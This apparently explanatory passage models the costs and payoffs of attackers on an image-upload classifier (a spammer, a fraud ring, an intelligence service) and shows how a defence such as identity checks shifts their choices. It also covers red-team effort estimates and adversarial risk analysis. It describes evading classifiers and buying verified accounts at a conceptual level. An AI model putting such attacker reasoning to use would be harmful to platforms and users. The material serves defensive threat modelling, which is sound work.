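| Effort cost per attempt | $0.10 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Replaceable loss per blocked image | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Irreplaceable loss | None | Arrest, as bad as losing $500,000 | Exposure, as bad as losing $5 million |
| Chance of that loss per attempt | None | 0.01% | 1% |
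| Average cost of one success | $1.50 | $1,005 | $255,000 |

The last row uses the formula for repeated attempts. Each of the ring's attempts takes $50 of effort, uses up 45 cents' worth of accounts on average, and carries a risk of arrest valued at another $50. One attempt in ten succeeds, so a success costs about $1,005. For the intelligence service, exposure counts as an irreplaceable loss because nobody would believe the photograph afterwards.

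All three attacks are profitable, but their main costs differ. Lost accounts make up more than three quarters of the spammer's cost. The ring's cost is about half effort and half risk of arrest. The risk of exposure makes up 98% of the intelligence service's cost, and the price of accounts is negligible.

### The easiest other route

The spammer could move to another network, and the ring could send its advertisement by text message. The intelligence service could hijack the accounts of well-known users. That would take $600,000 of work but, in this example, carry almost no risk of exposure. For now, new accounts are the cheaper way to spread the photograph, so the attack that uses them stays on the list.

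An attacker's best attack can depend on parts of a system far from the classifier. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) demonstrates this with a simplified self-driving car. The method calculates the best attack in every state from the car's possible states (such as keeping its lane or braking), the attacker's chance of controlling each decision, and what the car would otherwise do.

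Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop. Making its camera detect an obstacle that isn't there is fairly simple, while faking an emergency vehicle's radio signal is much harder and riskier. One phantom obstacle is enough if the car brakes for obstacles, but if it steers around them, the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes, even though the camera's classifier is just as easy to fool.

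The method is still being developed, and its attacker faces no penalty. An owner can apply the same idea on paper by asking, for each attacker, what must happen after the classifier errs for the attacker to benefit. For example, the ring earns nothing until a user sees the advertisement, believes it and sends money.

### One defence with three results

Now the network starts to check identity documents, which raises the price of a usable new account to $100 because attackers have to buy verified accounts from sellers. In this example, police find fraud rings by following the victims' money, so the ring's chance of arrest does not change. The intelligence service has no victims who pay it, but each purchase from a criminal seller leaves a trace that investigators could follow, so its chance of exposure per attempt rises from 1% to 5%.

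| | Spammer | Fraud ring | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one success before the check | $1.50 | $1,005 | $255,000 |
| Cost of one success after the check | $23.70 | $1,090 | $1.26 million |
| Attack value | $2 | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Likely response | Leaves | Continues | Hijacks existing accounts |

The check drives the spammer away and takes about 2% of the ring's profit. The intelligence service could still gain by using new accounts, but hijacking old ones now costs less than half as much as using new ones. The network would see fewer suspicious new accounts and might conclude that the service had given up. The network would do better to protect the accounts of journalists and politicians before it introduces the check.

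Lowering the attack value would work better against the ring. If the ring's income grows steadily while an advertisement stays up, removing advertisements in a fifth of the time would reduce the value of a success to $1,000, which is less than a success costs.

### Ranking the attacks

The attack value helps predict what an attacker will do, but the ranking should depend on the harm to the network and its users. In an example from Cantelli-Forti and colleagues, a patent that cost its owner $1 million to develop may be worth far more to a competitor that already has production lines and customers. An owner who considered only the development cost would underestimate how hard the competitor might try to steal it.

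In the upload example, again with invented figures, the yearly harm before the identity check is:

- Spammer: a million images at 20 cents each, or $200,000.
- Fraud ring: 200 advertisements at $6,000 each, or $1.2 million. Users lose $5,000 of each $6,000, and the network spends the rest on complaints.
- Intelligence service: a 10% chance of a $10 million loss, or $1 million on average.

The identity check stops only spam, the least harmful of these attacks. That is worth at most $200,000 a year, minus the loss from honest people who never join because they refuse to send their documents. The network could easily show that spam had fallen, but the two larger problems would remain.

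The intelligence service ranks first if its chance of success in a given year is above 12% and last if it is below 2%. Nobody can estimate such a chance that closely, so the network should treat the ring and the service as about equally urgent. The ranking also depends on whose losses the network counts. If it ignores its users' losses, the ring's yearly harm falls to $200,000, the same as the spammer's.

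Spam would become profitable again only if an image earned almost 12 times the estimated attack value, so even a large error in that estimate would not change the prediction that the spammer will leave. The prediction depends much more on the price of accounts. The spammer profits whenever a verified account costs less than about $7, and the gang in Jiaozhou sold verified accounts for roughly $3 to $7. Before spending money on identity checks, the network should find out what accounts that have passed such checks sell for.

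Cantelli-Forti and colleagues recommend a similar test for decoys. Defenders can measure their own costs accurately but have to infer the attacker's from signs such as time spent and commands typed. So before claiming that a decoy costs the attacker more than the defender, they should check that this remains true under cautious assumptions.

### Where the estimates can come from

The owner can count blocked images and banned accounts from the logs, and can roughly estimate how many attacks succeeded by reviewing a sample of the allowed images.

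Sellers advertise the price of accounts, and researchers and police sometimes publish it. This price is an upper limit on what a lost account costs an attacker, because some attackers can make accounts themselves for less. The advertised price can also be misleading if half the accounts stop working within a day.

An owner can estimate an attacker's effort by hiring a red team, a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission, and recording its hours. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write the attack's code, which the dated changes in a software project can show. They call this measure imperfect. It leaves out the time people spend thinking, and the first success usually takes far more work than the next hundred. A red team's hours also don't measure the penalties an attacker faces.

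Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of weaknesses, give a rough upper limit on the effort an attack takes. If someone claims a $5,000 bounty within a week for a way past the filter, at least one skilled person found the work worthwhile at that price. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of security, since perhaps nobody tried.

Court records contain sentences, prices and sometimes profits, but only for people who were caught. The largest figure in a case may not be the attacker's gain, as with the face value of the Chinese tax invoices. The records can also help estimate the chance of arrest, which is easier to judge per year than per attempt. The ring in the example makes 2,000 attempts a year, so a 0.01% chance of arrest per attempt adds up to about 18% a year. That would be plausible if police caught between one in five and one in six of the rings they knew about each year,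 but the true figure would be lower because police probably don't know about every ring.

An owner can also infer an attacker's characteristics from observed behaviour, and *SHERLOC* (2026) presents a method for doing so. Tests on fairly simple models show that the method can reproduce the attacker's behaviour without identifying the true characteristics. Defences based on the inferred characteristics still achieved about 90% to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true ones would have brought.

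Hardening a model against the attacks it already faces is easier than predicting how attackers will respond to a new defence. For example, a spammer who stops after 20 bans may have run out of money or may have found that the advertisement earns too little. Faster bans would make the spammer stop sooner in either case, but a spammer who ran out of money is the only one likely to come back after getting more.

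### Ranges instead of single figures

Adversarial risk analysis, which the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, is a way to forecast an attacker's choices without knowing the attacker's exact values. The owner describes each uncertain value as a range, with a probability for each part of it. A computer draws one figure from each range and calculates what an attacker with those figures would do. After thousands of draws, the owner estimates the probability of each attack method from the share of draws in which the attacker chose it. The owner repeats this for each possible defence and picks the one with the best expected result.

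The intelligence service's loss from exposure is the hardest of its figures to estimate. Suppose that, instead of assuming $5 million, the network treats every amount from $1 million to $20 million as equally likely and keeps the other figures fixed. Before the identity check, new accounts are cheaper than hijacked ones if the loss is below $11.9 million, which has a probability of 57%. After the check, they are cheaper only if the loss is below $2.4 million, which has a probability of 7%.

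With the single figure of $5 million, the service seemed certain to use new accounts if the network had no check. With the range, there is a 43% chance that it would hijack accounts even without the check. It therefore makes sense to protect well-known users whether or not the network introduces the check.

These percentages depend on how the network spreads probability across possible losses. It could reasonably consider a loss between $1 million and $2 million as likely as one between $10 million and $20 million, which would change the results from 57% and 7% to 83% and 29%. The check still makes new accounts much less attractive, but an owner who reported "7%" to the board would overstate the precision of the estimate.

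### Attackers for whom cost hardly matters

A reviewer asked Apruzzese and colleagues whether measuring human effort makes sense when the attacker is a state. They answered that it makes little sense if the state has unlimited resources, but that a paper should then openly say that it assumes an attacker with a whole country's backing and a willingness to spend heavily. They added that this should not be the default assumption, because even states have limits. A classifier's owner can likewise write the assumption next to the attacker's name in the threat model. Otherwise, a colleague may later propose raising the price of accounts to keep out a state that is assumed to be willing to pay it.

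Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, include this type of attacker in a formal model. They study groups of AI agents in finance that all rely on the same underlying model, but their formula for the attacker's payoff is general:

U = λH − κ − Π

Here H is the expected harm, λ is how much the attacker values harm, κ is the cost of the attack, and Π is the expected penalty for being identified. A profit-seeking criminal has a small λ, and a large Π if the target is important enough to provoke a serious investigation. A state preparing for a conflict may have a large λ and a Π close to zero.

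The model predicts when an attacker will choose a well-defended target that many organisations share over a single, easier one. The attacker prefers the shared target if the number of organisations that depend on it exceeds

K* = v/M + C/(λM)

where M is the harm to each organisation that shares the target, v the harm from attacking the easier target, and C the additional cost of the shared target, including penalties. Imagine a company that sells one upload filter to many networks. Attacking this supplier costs $500,000 more than attacking a single network, and the harm is $10,000 per network in both cases. With λ = 1, the attacker chooses the supplier only if it has more than 51 customers. With λ = 10 the number falls to 6, and with λ = 100 two customers are enough. As λ grows, the cost C disappears from the decision.

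Nagaraj and Lee also prove that a rare attacker of this type can completely determine the worst losses, even when nearly all attacks come from criminals. In the upload example, the intelligence service succeeds in 10% of years, so the worst 5% of years all include its $10 million loss, whatever the network does about spam and fraud. Criminals caused most past incidents, so those incidents give little information about such years. An owner should therefore keep two lists, one ranking attacks by average yearly harm and one showing the worst each attacker could do.

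If an attacker really does ignore costs, the threat model can leave out effort and penalties and cover only whether the attack is possible and how much harm it could do. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only effective defence against irreversible harm is to remove the dangerous option in advance, and that in their model more spending on detection can push an attacker towards such harm. The network could, for instance, prevent any new image of a candidate from reaching more than 1,000 people in the week before an election until an employee has looked at it. This would delay some honest news photographs, and that delay would also be irreversible.

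However, few attackers ignore all expenses and risks. The intelligence service in the example would not notice if accounts cost $100 or even $1,000, but it changes its method when exposure becomes more likely. It is more useful to write "the price of accounts does not matter to this attacker" than "cost does not matter".

### When to redo an estimate

For every important estimate, the owner can record the date, the source and the value at which the decision would change. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a precise threat model lets later researchers recalculate what an attack costs and compare the result with the original. With this record, the owner can also see quickly whether a piece of news matters. For example, the spammer would return if the price of verified accounts fell from $100 to $6, but not if it fell to $60.

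A new tool can suddenly change the effort cost, particularly if AI agents take over work that people used to do. If a tool cut the ring's effort cost from $50 to $5 per attempt, the cost of a success would fall from $1,090 to $640, and faster removal of advertisements would no longer be enough to make the fraud unprofitable. The network's own plans can matter just as much. If it lets users send each other money, a successful fraud may bring in more than before, and the payments team may not think to tell the people who run the filter.

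A failed prediction is another reason to revisit the estimates. If spam has not fallen a month after the identity check begins, at least one figure is wrong, and the price of accounts is the first one to check. The value of an attack to the intelligence service depends on the political calendar, so the network should estimate it again before each election, early enough to protect the accounts that the service might hijack.
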